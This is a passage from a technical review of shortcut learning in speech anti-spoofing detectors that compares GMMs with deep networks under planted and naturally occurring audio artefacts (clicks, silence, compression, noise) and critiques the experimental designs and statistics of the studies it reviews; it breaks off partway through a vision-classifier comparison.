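### Crossing front ends and back ends

A comparison between a GMM on cepstral coefficients and a deep network on a learned encoder is confounded. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues define confounding as the inability to separate several possible influences on a measurement.

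We can compare the classifiers by training both back ends on both front ends. The table shows invented increases in EER, in percentage points, when an artefact moves from one class to the other.

| Front end | GMM | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Cepstral coefficients | 12 | 20 |
| Learned encoder | 22 | 30 |

The usual comparison, between the top-left and bottom-right cells, would show an 18-point difference. In the crossed design, the network accounts for 8 of these points and the encoder for 10. If the network instead added 2 points on one front end and 14 on the other, the effect of depth would depend on the features, and averaging the two would be misleading.

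Shim and colleagues' experiments cover the first row of such a table. They tested a GMM and a convolutional network, LCNN, on the same features, linear-frequency cepstral coefficients, so a difference between these two is easier to attribute to the back end than a difference between the GMM and AASIST.

The encoder should be frozen during the main comparison, because otherwise the deep back end could adapt the encoder's features to the artefact while the GMM could not. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) makes a similar distinction for images. Training a simple classifier on a frozen encoder shows how easily a shortcut can be fitted to existing features, while training the whole network shows how the features develop. A separate comparison with a trainable encoder would measure the effect of learning features from the artefact.

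Both back ends should also receive the same features for each frame. A GMM may struggle with the hundreds of features that an encoder produces, so the experimenter can compress them to 60 without using the labels and give those to both back ends. The network should have about as many parameters as the two GMMs combined, roughly 124,000 in Chettri and colleagues' detector, so that the back ends don't differ in size. The experimenter can then test a larger network to measure the effect of size separately.

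### Planting an artefact of known strength

A natural artefact has an unknown strength, and removing it may also remove real evidence. A planted artefact avoids both problems if the experimenter chooses it carefully. One option is a faint tone at a single frequency that runs through the whole recording. The tone masks little of the speech, does not change the recording's length, and is still present wherever the detector crops it.

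The experimenter should set both properties that Hermann and colleagues distinguish, predictivity and availability. For predictivity, let a share p of genuine training recordings and 1 − p of spoofed ones have the tone, chosen at random. With equally large classes, half of all recordings have the tone whatever the value of p. Adding the tone to a recording should change an ideal classifier's log-likelihood ratio by

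2·log(p / (1 − p))

The training data justify a rise in score of 0 for p = 50%, 1.7 for p = 70% and 4.4 for p = 90%. If a classifier's score rises by 6 when p is 90%, it relies on the tone too much. This benchmark separates excessive reliance from sensible use of a cue that predicted the label.

Using several values of p also tests the measure of reliance, because a measure that did not rise with p would be suspect. *ICON decomposition* trained ten networks with the microscope lens inserted at rates from 0% to 90%, and the networks relied on the lens more as the rate rose.

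The tone's availability depends on its loudness, but a tone of the same loudness may not be equally available in both front ends. To check this, the experimenter can train a simple classifier to detect the tone from each front end's output. If it succeeds on the cepstral coefficients but not on the encoder's features, a difference in reliance may arise only because the encoder discards information about the tone. The experimenter could then adjust the loudness separately for each front end until the tone is equally easy to detect in both.

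### A sham intervention

Adding a tone could disturb a classifier even if the tone never helped it predict a label. A sham intervention measures this disturbance. It should match the real intervention in everything except its link with the label.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows why the match needs to be close. The experiments gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint that named a wrong answer, and tested whether the models used the hint again when they explained their choice. In one model, Eftekharizadeh estimated a direction in the internal activity that represented the hint. Altering the activity along this direction had a clearly larger effect than altering it along a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction estimated in the same way from scrambled hint labels produced 61% to 76% of the effect, so a comparison with the random direction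 alone would have made the evidence look much stronger than it was.

In the spoofing experiment, training with p = 50% is equivalent to scrambling the labels, because the tone occurs just as often but carries no information about the label. If adding the tone changes this classifier's score by 0.5 and changes the score of a classifier trained with p = 90% by 3.5, only the difference of 3 is evidence of reliance on the tone. Each combination of front end and back end needs its own sham control, because some may be more easily disturbed than others.

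Eftekharizadeh also recommends checking how much an intervention actually changes the input, since edits of the same nominal strength can affect it differently. For example, a tone at a fixed volume is more prominent in a quiet recording than in a loud one. If a classifier reacts no more to the intervention than to the sham, the experiment has not established reliance, but the classifier may still rely on the artefact in a way that the test missed.

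### Training, thresholds and statistical tests

All the classifiers should use the same augmentation, or none, because augmentation can weaken the tone's link with the label. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (2025) added a coloured patch to images after random cropping and mirroring, so that neither could move it or cut it off. Adding the tone after augmentation would likewise keep its strength the same for every classifier.

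Separating the effect of a training method from luck requires several random seeds. In *Collapse, Not Invariance*, Lysikova, Borodin and colleagues (2026) trained the detector AASIST3 with eight objectives and three seeds each. Adding an extra term to the usual objective reduced the average EER from 34.9% to 30.7% with one seed, but with another seed the EER was 57.5%, the worst of all 24 runs. The extra term had so little weight that the two objectives were almost identical, so the seed probably caused most of the difference. Three seeds revealed this variation but were too few to estimate it well. GMM training also starts from random values, so the GMM needs several seeds too.

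Four of the 24 networks had also collapsed, giving almost the same internal representation to every recording. Their average EERs of 48% to 53% looked like ordinary poor performance, and they seemed the most stable when measured by the raw change in representation after augmentation. A collapsed network would also look robust in an experiment on artefacts, because its scores would hardly change when the tone was added. The experimenter should therefore check that every classifier can detect spoofing without the tone before interpreting a low sensitivity to it.

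The scores also need a common scale. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten can leave its decisions unchanged, but it makes the measured change in score ten times as large. The experimenter can use a development set, prepared like the training data but kept separate, to convert each classifier's scores to log-likelihood ratios. The experimenter can then compare the score changes of a GMM and a network with each other and with the ideal change of 4.4.

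The threshold for counting errors should come from the same development set. Rubio and colleagues set theirs on the unaltered test data, then kept it fixed when they altered the recordings. This makes the unaltered results look slightly too good, because the threshold was fitted to those recordings. They also measured the relative increase in a detector's error cost, which can exaggerate the sensitivity of an accurate detector. A rise from 0.01 to 0.03 is a 200% increase, while a rise from 0.20 to 0.22 is a 10% increase, although both are rises of 0.02. The absolute increase is a better basis for comparing classifiers.

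Finally, every classifier should score the same test recordings with and without the tone. Suppose two recordings score 3 and −2 without it and 4 and −1 with it. The recordings' scores differ by 5, but the tone raises each score by 1. A paired test uses these changes, so differences between recordings don't obscure the tone's effect.

Recordings of the same speaker, or from the same speech generator, are not independent. In another version of their regression, Sahidullah and colleagues include separate terms for variation between speakers and between types of attack. Thousands of test recordings also cannot make up for having only one training run. To test whether deep networks rely on the tone more, researchers should first calculate the average change for each run, then compare these averages across seeds.

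Four classifiers give six pairs to compare, and each test raises the chance of a false positive. *Spoofed training data for speech spoofing countermeasure can be efficiently created* (2022) averages the EER over several runs and uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction. For six comparisons at a significance level of 0.05, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/6, or about 0.008, and the next below 0.05/5 = 0.01. The limit keeps rising until one comparison fails, and that comparison and all later ones count as not significant.

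## Five spoofing detectors with artefacts removed or added at test time

Chettri and colleagues applied test-time interventions to five trained detectors, three shallow and two deep. They looked for artefacts already in the training data rather than planting their own. Their work followed a 2018 discovery about one type of shallow detector.

### Digital silence in the first version of the dataset

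Chettri and Sturm, in *A Deeper Look At Gaussian Mixture Model Based Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2018), examined what GMMs had learned from the first version of ASVspoof 2017. The spoofed recordings in this dataset are genuine speech played through a device and recorded again. They trained GMMs on six sets of hand-designed features, and the most accurate had an EER of 14.8%. They plotted this model's score frame by frame for a genuine recording that it accepted with great confidence. Most of the score came from a few frames of digital silence near the start, which the spoofed recordings lacked.

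They then copied the first 60 milliseconds of this recording to the start of every test recording, genuine or spoofed. The best GMM's EER rose to 44.4%, close to chance. With four of the other feature sets, the EER rose to between 34% and 38%. But with constant-Q cepstral coefficients, which measure low frequencies more finely than high ones, it rose only from 17.8% to 18.7%. All these systems used a GMM back end, so the features probably account for most of this difference.

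Removing the first 60 milliseconds from every test recording did much less harm, raising the best GMM's EER only to 18.0%, probably because most genuine recordings had no digital silence to remove.

The doctoral thesis *Voice biometric system security* (Chettri, 2020) describes the same attack on a linear SVM. The SVM's i-vectors came from the same frame features that the best GMM used, but its EER hardly changed, from 20.9% to 20.5%.

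The SVM may still have used the silence, because the attack altered both classes and an equal shift in every score would leave the EER unchanged. In a GMM, the shift depends on the recording's length. For example, silent frames that add 600 to the summed score raise the average by about 6 in a recording of 100 frames, but by only about 1.5 in one of 400.

The organisers released a corrected version 2.0 of the dataset after this discovery. *Analysing Replay Spoofing Countermeasure Performance Under Varied Conditions* (Chettri, Sturm and Benetos, 2018) found that a few quiet frames at the start of 286 of the 1,507 genuine training recordings in that version still gave the GMM a strong cue.

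### Artefacts in version 2.0

For the 2020 study, Chettri and colleagues inspected every training and development recording and the 1,298 genuine evaluation recordings, but not the 12,008 spoofed evaluation recordings. The table shows how often each feature occurred at the start of a recording.

| Feature | Genuine: training, development, evaluation | Spoofed: training, development |
|---|---|---|
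| No speech in the first 300 ms | 60.5%, 73.6%, 69.1% | 31.3%, 58.9% |
| Click | 36.4%, 23.6%, 41.1% | 2.5%, 0% |
| Over 10 ms of digital silence | 19.1%, 2.0%, 10.1% | 0%, 0% |
| Telephone keypad tone | 0%, 0%, 0% | 45.6%, 16.6% |

To produce the replayed speech, the dataset's makers joined genuine recordings into longer files with a keypad tone at each boundary, replayed these files, and used the tones to cut the result apart. Some cuts left part of a tone in the recording. The cutting may also explain why spoofed recordings so often start with speech.

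### The five detectors

The three shallow detectors are the GMM, the SVM and cosine scoring, which compares angles between i-vectors. All three start from constant-Q cepstral coefficients. The other two detectors are convolutional networks. CNN1, modelled on the best system in the 2017 challenge, has nine convolutional layers and about 189,000 parameters. CNN2 has three convolutional layers and about 36,000 parameters.

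| Detector | Input | Development EER | Evaluation EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN1 | Spectrogram, 4 seconds | 7.7% | 10.7% |
| CNN2 | Spectrogram, 3 seconds | 7.4% | 13.4% |
| GMM | Cepstral coefficients for each frame | 9.2% | 13.7% |
| Cosine scoring | i-vector of 100 numbers | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| SVM | The same i-vector | 10.8% | 15.6% |

### Results on the evaluation set

In the first experiment, Chettri and colleagues took genuine recordings that began with a click and that a detector had accepted, cut off the first 100 milliseconds, and counted how many the detector now rejected. In the second, they trimmed everything before and after the speech from all accepted genuine recordings. In the third, they copied a 100-millisecond click from a genuine training recording to the start of spoofed recordings that a detector had rejected. They also tried 100 milliseconds of white noise at a random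 position, and Chettri reports the same test with digital silence.

The first column of results gives the share of affected recordings that changed class, with a 95% Wilson confidence interval. The other columns give the increase in percentage points over the whole genuine or spoofed class.

| Detector | Click removed | Non-speech trimmed: false rejections | Click added: false acceptances | Noise added: false acceptances | Silence added: false acceptances |
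|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN1 | 23.0% (19.6–26.8) | +40.0 | +40.9 | +38.2 | +2.5 |
| CNN2 | 11.8% (9.3–14.9) | +22.3 | +41.1 | +56.2 | +60.9 |
| GMM | 11.0% (8.6–14.0) | +33.1 | +47.7 | +5.5 | +5.5 |
| Cosine scoring | 6.6% (4.7–9.1) | +27.1 | +15.5 | +11.9 | +4.5 |
| SVM | 6.5% (4.7–9.1) | +26.9 | +16.3 | +11.1 | +4.4 |

CNN1 was clearly the most sensitive to losing the click, at 118 of 513 recordings. CNN2 (60 of 508) and the GMM (56 of 508) were almost equally sensitive, although CNN2 is a convolutional network and the GMM is a shallow classifier that uses different features. Cosine scoring (32 of 486) and the SVM (32 of 491) were the least sensitive. The intervals account for random sampling of recordings and assume that recordings are independent. The evaluation set has only 24 speakers, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

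Trimming did more damage than removing the click, and it changed the detectors' order of sensitivity. CNN2 was now the least sensitive, and the three shallow detectors fell between the two networks. On the development set, CNN2's false rejections rose by only 9.6 points, compared with 20 to 23 for the shallow detectors and 44 for CNN1. After trimming, the detectors also correctly rejected about half of the spoofed development recordings they had previously accepted, and two thirds for CNN1.

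Some of this effect may not involve an artefact. The pauses around speech can contain noise from the loudspeaker or room used to replay the recording, and a detector of replayed speech should use that noise.

Adding the click was a very effective attack on the GMM and both networks. The GMM's false acceptance rate rose from about 14% to 62%, while the SVM's rose from about 16% to 32%. The click also made the GMM accept 142 of the 179 genuine recordings it had rejected, but the SVM accepted only 53 of the 204 it had rejected.

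Removing the keypad tones had almost no effect, although nearly half of the spoofed training recordings contained one. Cutting the first 250 milliseconds from spoofed development recordings with a tone changed at most 2.2% of any detector's decisions. The detectors may not have learned to use the tones. But the shortened recordings still tended to begin with speech, which also marked them as spoofed, so the experiment could have missed some reliance on the tones.

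The white noise results are harder to interpret because the level of one noise is uncertain. Chettri and colleagues also tried a weaker noise, which raised false acceptances by 17.6 points for CNN2, 9.5 for CNN1 and 2 to 3 for the shallow detectors. They label it 6 decibels below the speech, but their formula lacks the usual factor of 10. If they used the formula as printed, the noise was 60 decibels below the speech, with a millionth of its power. The missing factor doesn't affect the louder noise in the table, which had the same power as the speech.

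### Two networks and one silence

Digital silence raised false acceptances by 60.9 points for CNN2 but by 2.5 for CNN1, the largest difference in the table, even though both are deep networks. Chettri suggests that this is because their front ends divide the audio differently. CNN1's spectrogram uses 108-millisecond windows, so even a window centred on 100 milliseconds of silence includes some of the recording. CNN2's windows last 32 milliseconds and start every 10 milliseconds, so about seven of them fit entirely within the silence.

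The silence therefore produces blank columns in CNN2's spectrogram but not in CNN1's. This explanation remains untested, since the networks also differ in size and depth. However, it shows how a single front-end setting could determine whether an artefact reaches the network.

CNN1 was sensitive to other changes at the start of a recording. In an earlier experiment, Chettri replaced the first and last 400 milliseconds of correctly detected spoofed recordings with the opening of a genuine one. The EER on the evaluation set rose from 10.6% to 29.8%. Chettri also shortened the openings of spoofed recordings that the network had wrongly accepted, so that speech began sooner, and the EER fell to 7.8%.

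### How detectors combine frames

The SVM and cosine scoring gave nearly the same results in every column, although only the SVM learns weights that separate the classes. Both use i-vectors. The GMM uses the same frame features without i-vectors, and its results with the added click were much more like those of the networks. The GMM and the SVM are both shallow, so depth cannot explain the difference between them, but the way they combine frames might.

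Take the earlier example of digital silence in a GMM, but with 300 frames of speech that each score −1 and 10 silent frames that each score +60. The average is now

(300 × −1 + 10 × 60) / 310 = +0.97

With a threshold of 0, a spoofed recording with these scores passes as genuine.

A frame score of +60 is plausible. The logarithm of a bell curve falls with the square of the distance from its centre, and the GMM sums these drops over all 60 features. Suppose a silent frame lies at the centre of a genuine cluster and 1.41 standard deviations from the centre of the nearest spoofed cluster on every feature. If the clusters have equal weights and spreads, the spoofed cluster's log-likelihood is lower by 1.41²/2 = 1 per feature, or 60 in total.

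An i-vector is based on sums of features, not sums of log-likelihoods. In the simplest case, a background model with a single cluster, the i-vector depends on a recording's average feature values. If the silent frames differ from the speech by 1.41 standard deviations, they shift these averages by

(10 / 310) × 1.41 = 0.05 standard deviations

A real background model has many clusters, and a cluster that receives mostly silent frames could shift further. But the i-vector calculation gives little weight to a cluster with few frames, so a short artefact tends to influence an i-vector less than it influences a GMM's average score.

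Chettri and colleagues also suggest that combining features across frames reduced the click's influence on the i-vectors, but they did not test this separately. The 2018 experiment supports the idea, because the GMM and the SVM used the same frame features and only the GMM's EER rose.

The explanation also fits the trimming results, where the i-vector detectors lost much of their advantage over the GMM. A click lasts a tenth of a second, but the non-speech that trimming removes can fill half of a recording. For example, "Ok Google" takes 0.7 to 0.8 seconds to say, but 1,282 evaluation recordings of it last more than 1.5 seconds. Removing that much sound changes the average features as well as the average score.

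However, averaging does not make a GMM sensitive to every short sound. The loud noise affected the GMM less than the i-vector detectors. The click came from a genuine training recording, so the genuine mixture probably fitted it well, whereas the noise was synthetic and both mixtures may have fitted it badly. Chettri and colleagues also point out that they scaled the noise to the power of each test recording but added the click at its original volume.

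### Copying short recordings

The networks need an input of fixed length, so Chettri and colleagues repeated each short recording until it filled the required three or four seconds. For example, if a 0.1-second click precedes a 0.8-second phrase, the click occurs five times in CNN1's four-second input (at 0, 0.9, 1.8, 2.7 and 3.6 seconds), four times in CNN2's three-second input, and only once in the GMM's input.

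They believe that these copies help explain why CNN1 was more sensitive than CNN2 to losing the click, and why networks were more sensitive in general. But repeating a recording copies the speech too, so the click's share hardly changes. It fills 11% of the original recording, 12.5% of CNN1's input and 13% of CNN2's. The number of copies can still matter, because the last layers of these networks have separate weights for different positions in the spectrogram and can respond to each copy separately.

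Copying cannot explain all the differences between the two networks. The average training recording lasts about 2.7 seconds, so a click at its start would occur twice in either network's input. Adding the click raised both networks' false acceptances by about 41 points. Silence affected CNN2 far more than the other network, even though CNN2's input was shorter.

Noise at the start of a recording raised false acceptances by 48.9 points for CNN1 and 71.1 for CNN2, compared with 38.2 and 56.2 for noise at a random position. Chettri and colleagues attribute this to copying as well, since a sound at the start also appears in an incomplete last copy. But the clicks in the training recordings also occurred at the start, which could explain the difference too. A fairer test would pad short recordings without repeating the artefact, then retrain the networks.

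### A network that scores single frames

Chettri and colleagues built a sixth detector, a network that scores each frame without seeing its neighbours and averages the results, as a GMM does. It has four fully connected layers and about 103,000 weights, which makes it close to the GMM in size. However, its input is a spectrogram frame of 257 values rather than the GMM's cepstral features.

The frame-level network also differs from the GMM in how it scores a frame. Its output lies between 0 and 1, so no single frame can dominate the average. In the worked example, a score of −1 corresponds to a probability of 0.27 and a score of +60 to a probability of almost exactly 1. Averaging the probabilities gives

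(300 × 0.27 + 10 × 1) / 310 = 0.29

The recording is therefore still classified as spoofed at a threshold of 0.5. If this is why the frame-level network resists short artefacts, the GMM's weakness comes from averaging scores that have no upper limit, and capping each frame's score might reduce that weakness.

The frame-level network performed poorly when trained on the original recordings, with an EER of 29.0% on the evaluation set. It did much better after retraining on trimmed speech.

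### Retraining on trimmed speech

Chettri and colleagues cut everything before and after the speech from the training recordings and retrained all six detectors. They marked the start and end of speech by hand in the training recordings and automatically in the test recordings. They then repeated the click attack, this time trimming every test recording and adding the click to both classes. The table gives the EER on the evaluation set.

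| Detector | Original, before attack | Original, after attack | Retrained, before attack | Retrained, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN1 | 10.7% | 36.2% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
| CNN2 | 13.4% | 22.6% | 14.8% | 21.0% |
| GMM | 13.7% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 19.7% |
| Cosine scoring | 14.8% | 18.1% | 18.9% | 19.1% |
| SVM | 15.6% | 18.8% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Frame-level network | 29.0% | 31.5% | 15.9% | 17.9% |

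Retraining raised the five main detectors' pre-attack EERs by 1.4 to 4.6 points. The GMM's EER rose the most and CNN2's the least, so by this measure the shallow detectors did not depend less on the sound around the speech. The frame-level network's EER fell by 13 points, perhaps because the network no longer had to label isolated frames of background noise as genuine or spoofed.

The attack harmed the retrained detectors much less, but comparing the increases in the table overstates the improvement. The first column for the original detectors comes from untrimmed recordings, so their increase combines the effects of trimming and adding the click. For the retrained detectors, that column already includes trimming, so their increase comes only from the click.

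The retrained detectors can also serve as a rough sham control, because their training recordings no longer began with clicks. CNN2's EER still rose by 6.2 points, so the click probably disturbs this network even when it has not learned to associate clicks with genuine speech. Subtracting each retrained detector's increase from that of the original detector leaves 22.1 points for CNN1, 7.4 for the GMM, 3.2 for the SVM, 3.1 for cosine scoring, 3.0 for CNN2 and 0.5 for the frame-level network. These differences still include the effect of trimming on the original detectors. They suggest that CNN1 relied heavily on the sound at the edges of recordings, but not that CNN2 relied on it more than the SVM did.

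Chettri and colleagues consider the frame-level network the most robust. It had the lowest EER after retraining and attack, but only by 0.1 points, and the attack raised its EER by more than those of the three retrained shallow detectors. Its original EER was also higher than the others', so it had less accuracy to lose.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

Chettri and colleagues altered only the recordings that a detector had classified correctly or, in some tests, incorrectly, so each detector had a different test set. This matters little for click removal because the sets overlap heavily. Every detector had accepted at least 486 of the roughly 533 genuine evaluation recordings that began with a click.

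A more serious problem is that these counts can change in only one direction. When the experimenters alter only genuine recordings that the detector had accepted, any random change in scores will add false rejections and can't remove any. Cutting 100 milliseconds from genuine recordings that have no click would have shown how many decisions change for this reason.

The thresholds came from the data being evaluated, so the GMM's was 0.33 on the development set and 0.71 on the evaluation set. Using the 0.33 threshold on the evaluation set would have let more fakes through even without an attack. It would also have affected how many decisions an artefact changes, since that depends on how many scores lie near the threshold.

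Chettri and colleagues report one training run for each detector, so the confidence intervals don't include variation between runs. Using the first version of the dataset, Chettri trained a similar convolutional network five times with different random starting weights, and its EER on the evaluation set ranged from 31.0% to 37.7%.

The detectors' features also differ along with their depth, and only a crossed design could separate the two effects.

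## Mixture models and neural networks trained on planted artefacts

Chettri and colleagues could test only the artefacts already in their dataset. Shim and colleagues planted artefacts in a newer dataset, ASVspoof 2019, and trained every detector from scratch. Sahidullah and colleagues extended this work with more configurations and a network trained with augmentation. A GMM was far more sensitive than that network to three of the five artefacts, but much of the network's advantage probably came from the augmentation.

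### Five planted artefacts

ASVspoof 2019 has six kinds of attack in the training data and thirteen in the test data. Both studies planted one artefact at a time:

- MP3 compression at a random bit rate
- white noise at a random volume
- loudness normalisation, which rescales a recording to a random level between −31 and −13 LUFS, a decibel scale of perceived loudness
- non-speech blanking, which replaces some of the frames without speech with zeros
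- μ-law coding, which rounds each sample to one of 255 levels, spaced more closely near zero, and leaves a faint rounding error

The GMM takes linear-frequency cepstral coefficients as input and has an EER of 7.92% on the original data. Sahidullah and colleagues compare it with AASIST, which is trained on raw waveforms with RawBoost augmentation. The table gives the EERs for the two inverted configurations, in which the artefact is in one class during training and in the other during testing.

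| Artefact | GMM, genuine altered in training | GMM, spoofed altered in training | AASIST, genuine altered in training | AASIST, spoofed altered in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 99.99% | 97.85% | 35.96% | 36.03% |
| White noise | 99.98% | 99.99% | 99.82% | 99.95% |
| Non-speech blanking | 81.67% | 90.53% | 1.90% | 27.06% |
| μ-law coding | 78.79% | 82.02% | 2.26% | 1.64% |
| Loudness normalisation | 8.44% | 9.00% | 7.79% | 9.88% |

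White noise made both the GMM and AASIST rank almost every spoofed recording above the genuine ones. Compression, blanking and μ-law coding harmed the GMM far more than AASIST. Moving loudness normalisation from one class in training to the other in test hurt AASIST much more, although the effects on the two detectors seem equal at first. The GMM's EER was already about 8% without any artefact, while AASIST's was only 1.32% or 2.20% when the same class had the artefact in training and test.

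Sahidullah and colleagues also altered only some of the test recordings in each class. The errors changed gradually as the proportion of altered recordings changed. AASIST was again the more robust detector overall, but noise still affected it strongly.

### The effect of augmentation

If the distortions that RawBoost adds to both classes resemble the planted artefact, they weaken the link between the artefact and the label. Suppose augmentation adds a random amount of distortion between 0 and 20 to every recording, and the artefact adds 1 more to each genuine one. The totals then run from 1 to 21 for genuine recordings and from 0 to 20 for spoofed ones, so only 5% of recordings can be classified with certainty from the total. If the artefact adds 15 instead, 75% can be.

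Augmentation during training could explain why AASIST did not rely on the faint rounding error of μ-law coding but did rely on noise, which was sometimes as loud as the speech. The GMM was trained without augmentation.

Shim and colleagues did not use RawBoost in their 2023 experiments, so their results give some idea of how a network behaves without it. However, a fault in their table, discussed below, makes it uncertain which network the figures describe. The next table gives the average EER of the two inverted configurations minus that of the two intensified ones, in percentage points. A classifier that ignored the artefact would score about 0, and one that relied only on it would score 100.

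| Artefact | GMM | Network without RawBoost | AASIST with RawBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 98.9 | 97.0 | 35.3 |
| White noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Non-speech blanking | 84.6 | 18.9 | 13.5 |
| μ-law coding | 80.0 | 44.7 | 0.2 |
| Loudness normalisation | 1.0 | 21.1 | 7.1 |

Without RawBoost, the network relied on compression almost as much as the GMM did, and it made substantial use of μ-law coding. It was also more sensitive than the GMM to loudness normalisation, with inverted EERs of 20.66% and 23.86%. The blanking results are the best evidence for the network, because its advantage there hardly depended on RawBoost.

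The front ends also differ, which may explain the results for loudness. Changing a recording's volume multiplies every sample by the same number. The cepstral front end takes logarithms, which turn this multiplier into an added constant that normally affects only the first coefficient of each frame. These features therefore give a GMM little information about volume, whereas AASIST receives the raw samples.

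These comparisons do not show that depth protects a detector from artefacts, because the GMM and AASIST also differ in front end and augmentation, and their ranking changes with the artefact. Both studies report a single EER for each configuration, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

Shim et al. and Sahidullah et al. both state that altering spoofed training recordings affects neural detectors more than altering genuine ones. For AASIST with RawBoost, this is clearly true only of blanking, where the EER was 27.06% when spoofed recordings were altered and 1.90% when genuine ones were. With compression and noise, the two inverted EERs were almost equal, and with μ-law coding, altering genuine recordings had the larger effect.

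### Two networks with identical results

Shim and colleagues tested two networks, LCNN and AASIST-L. Their table gives the same EER for both in every configuration, including 1.39% on the original data, yet they write that AASIST has the lowest error rate. Results from two networks with different inputs and designs would almost never match to two decimal places 21 times, so one set is probably a copy of the other. Their preprint has the same duplication, which rules out a typesetting error in the conference version.

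Without separate EERs for LCNN, the experiment cannot show whether a deep back end relies on the planted artefacts more or less than a GMM does. Those EERs would have been valuable because LCNN and the GMM share a front end.

The regression results do differ between the two networks, so they might seem to fill the gap. But the regression has problems of its own. For the GMM with μ-law coding, it gives a class separation d of 0.549 and an artefact effect β of 0.173. The fitted separation in the inverted configurations is therefore

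d − 2β = 0.549 − 2 × 0.173 = +0.203

A positive value means that genuine recordings score higher on average. But the GMM's EERs in these configurations were 78.79% and 82.02%, so it mostly ranked the classes in the wrong order.

The likely cause is the assumption that an artefact shifts both classes' scores by the same amount. The fitted values imply that only about a tenth of the test recordings are genuine. Because the rescaled scores average zero in each configuration, the average genuine score must lie nine times as far from zero as the average spoofed score. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, the GMM's EERs imply roughly these averages:

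| Class | Intensified configurations | Inverted configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 2.54 | −1.37 |
| Spoofed | −0.28 | 0.15 |

Between the two types of configuration, the average genuine score falls by 3.91 and the average spoofed score rises by 0.43. The regression represents both changes with one number, 2β, and most of the recordings it is fitted to are spoofed. Fitting it to scores like these gives 2β = 0.78 and an inverted separation of +0.17, although the true separation is −1.52. An artefact can therefore reverse a detector's ranking without making the fitted separation negative. The EERs better indicate which detector relied more on an artefact.

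The duplicated EERs probably belong to AASIST-L, judging by the same calculation. For μ-law coding, they imply d = 1.75 and β = 0.23. The published values are 1.760 and 0.236 for AASIST-L, but 0.346 and 0.475 for LCNN. The values for blanking also fit AASIST-L better. But for loudness normalisation, the duplicated EERs imply d = 2.17, which is closer to the published value for LCNN (2.119) than to the one for AASIST-L (0.625), so there may be another error in the loudness results.

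If so, the networks with and without RawBoost have closely related designs, and both use raw waveforms. The network with RawBoost would then be less sensitive to compression and μ-law coding mainly because of augmentation, although the two networks may also differ in size.

The extended study repeats the 2023 regression values for AASIST-L, but its EERs come from AASIST trained with RawBoost, so its regression and its table of errors are for different networks. The GMM's EERs are also identical in the four configurations with planted artefacts that the studies share (two intensified and two inverted), so the later study does not independently replicate them.

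### Artefacts already in the 2019 dataset

Sahidullah and colleagues also trained the detectors on unaltered data and changed only one class in the test set.

| Change at test time | GMM, spoofed altered | GMM, genuine altered | AASIST, spoofed altered | AASIST, genuine altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 4.01% | 61.26% | 1.62% | 3.96% |
| White noise | 21.06% | 32.28% | 1.06% | 13.27% |
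| Non-speech blanking | 1.82% | 87.18% | 1.56% | 1.82% |
| μ-law coding | 4.72% | 12.92% | 1.62% | 1.60% |
| Loudness normalisation | 8.28% | 8.32% | 1.52% | 2.38% |

The GMM treated blanked gaps as a strong sign of spoofing. Blanking the genuine recordings raised its EER from 7.92% to 87.18%, while blanking the spoofed ones reduced it to 1.82%. GMMs trained on the 2017 dataset learned the opposite rule and treated digital silence as a sign that a recording was genuine.

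Compression also pushed the GMM towards classifying recordings as spoofed. White noise increased the GMM's errors whichever class contained it, so noise probably damaged the real evidence as well. AASIST was much less sensitive to all of these changes except noise, but it again had the benefit of RawBoost.

Some of the GMM's reaction to blanking may come from the unfamiliar zeros rather than an artefact in the training data. To avoid this problem, Sahidullah and colleagues also looked for a relationship between the detectors' scores and the natural share of non-speech in each unaltered recording. They gave each recording a nuisance score ℓ, the log-likelihood ratio of its non-speech share under the genuine and spoofed training data. A high ℓ means that the share is more typical of genuine speech. They then fitted

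s = μ + β_spf·ℓ for spoofed recordings

s = μ + d + β_bon·ℓ for genuine recordings

with the extra terms for speakers and types of attack.

| Quantity | GMM | AASIST with RawBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Class separation at ℓ = 0 (d) | 1.47 | 7.63 |
| Slope for genuine recordings (β_bon) | 3.78 | 3.89 |
| Slope for spoofed recordings (β_spf) | −2.67 | −1.49 |
| Genuine slope divided by d | 2.57 | 0.51 |
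| Spoofed slope divided by d | −1.82 | −0.20 |

Relative to class separation, the GMM's slopes are about five times as large as AASIST's for genuine recordings and nine times as large for spoofed ones. These ratios differ mainly because AASIST separates the classes much better, which weakens them as evidence that the GMM depends more on non-speech. The genuine slopes themselves are almost equal, and dividing them by the standard deviation of the unexplained variation in scores gives 2.3 for the GMM and 2.7 for AASIST.

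The negative slopes for spoofed recordings are also hard to explain by a simple shortcut. If a detector used a share of non-speech typical of genuine recordings as evidence of genuine speech, it should give higher scores to spoofed recordings with a high ℓ, but both detectors gave them lower scores. Other properties that vary with non-speech may have caused this. The regression therefore shows that the scores are related to non-speech, but not how much either detector relies on non-speech.

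Estimated noise levels were much more weakly related to the scores, with slopes between −0.38 and 0.07. A simple classifier that used only these noise levels still had an EER of 34%, so the two classes differ in noise, but this does not mean that a detector uses the difference.

In a separate case study, Sahidullah and colleagues examined ECAPA, a deep network that judges whether two recordings come from the same speaker. With different-speaker pairs matched for gender and nationality, the EER was 0.39% when the same-speaker pairs came from one recording session and 2.63% when they came from different sessions. In the regression, sharing a session raised the score about a third as much as sharing a speaker did. The network had apparently learned to use the room, the microphone or other recording conditions. This test did not include a shallow classifier.

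### Differences among deep networks

Deep networks trained on the same planted artefact can also differ greatly from one another. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, added a white 4 × 4 pixel square to training images from four datasets, including handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The square's position depended on the class, so a network could find the right label without recognising the object.

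They compared a convolutional network with two other designs:

- a multilayer perceptron, which connects every pixel to every unit in its first hidden layer
- a vision transformer, which divides the image into tiles and learns how strongly each tile should influence the others

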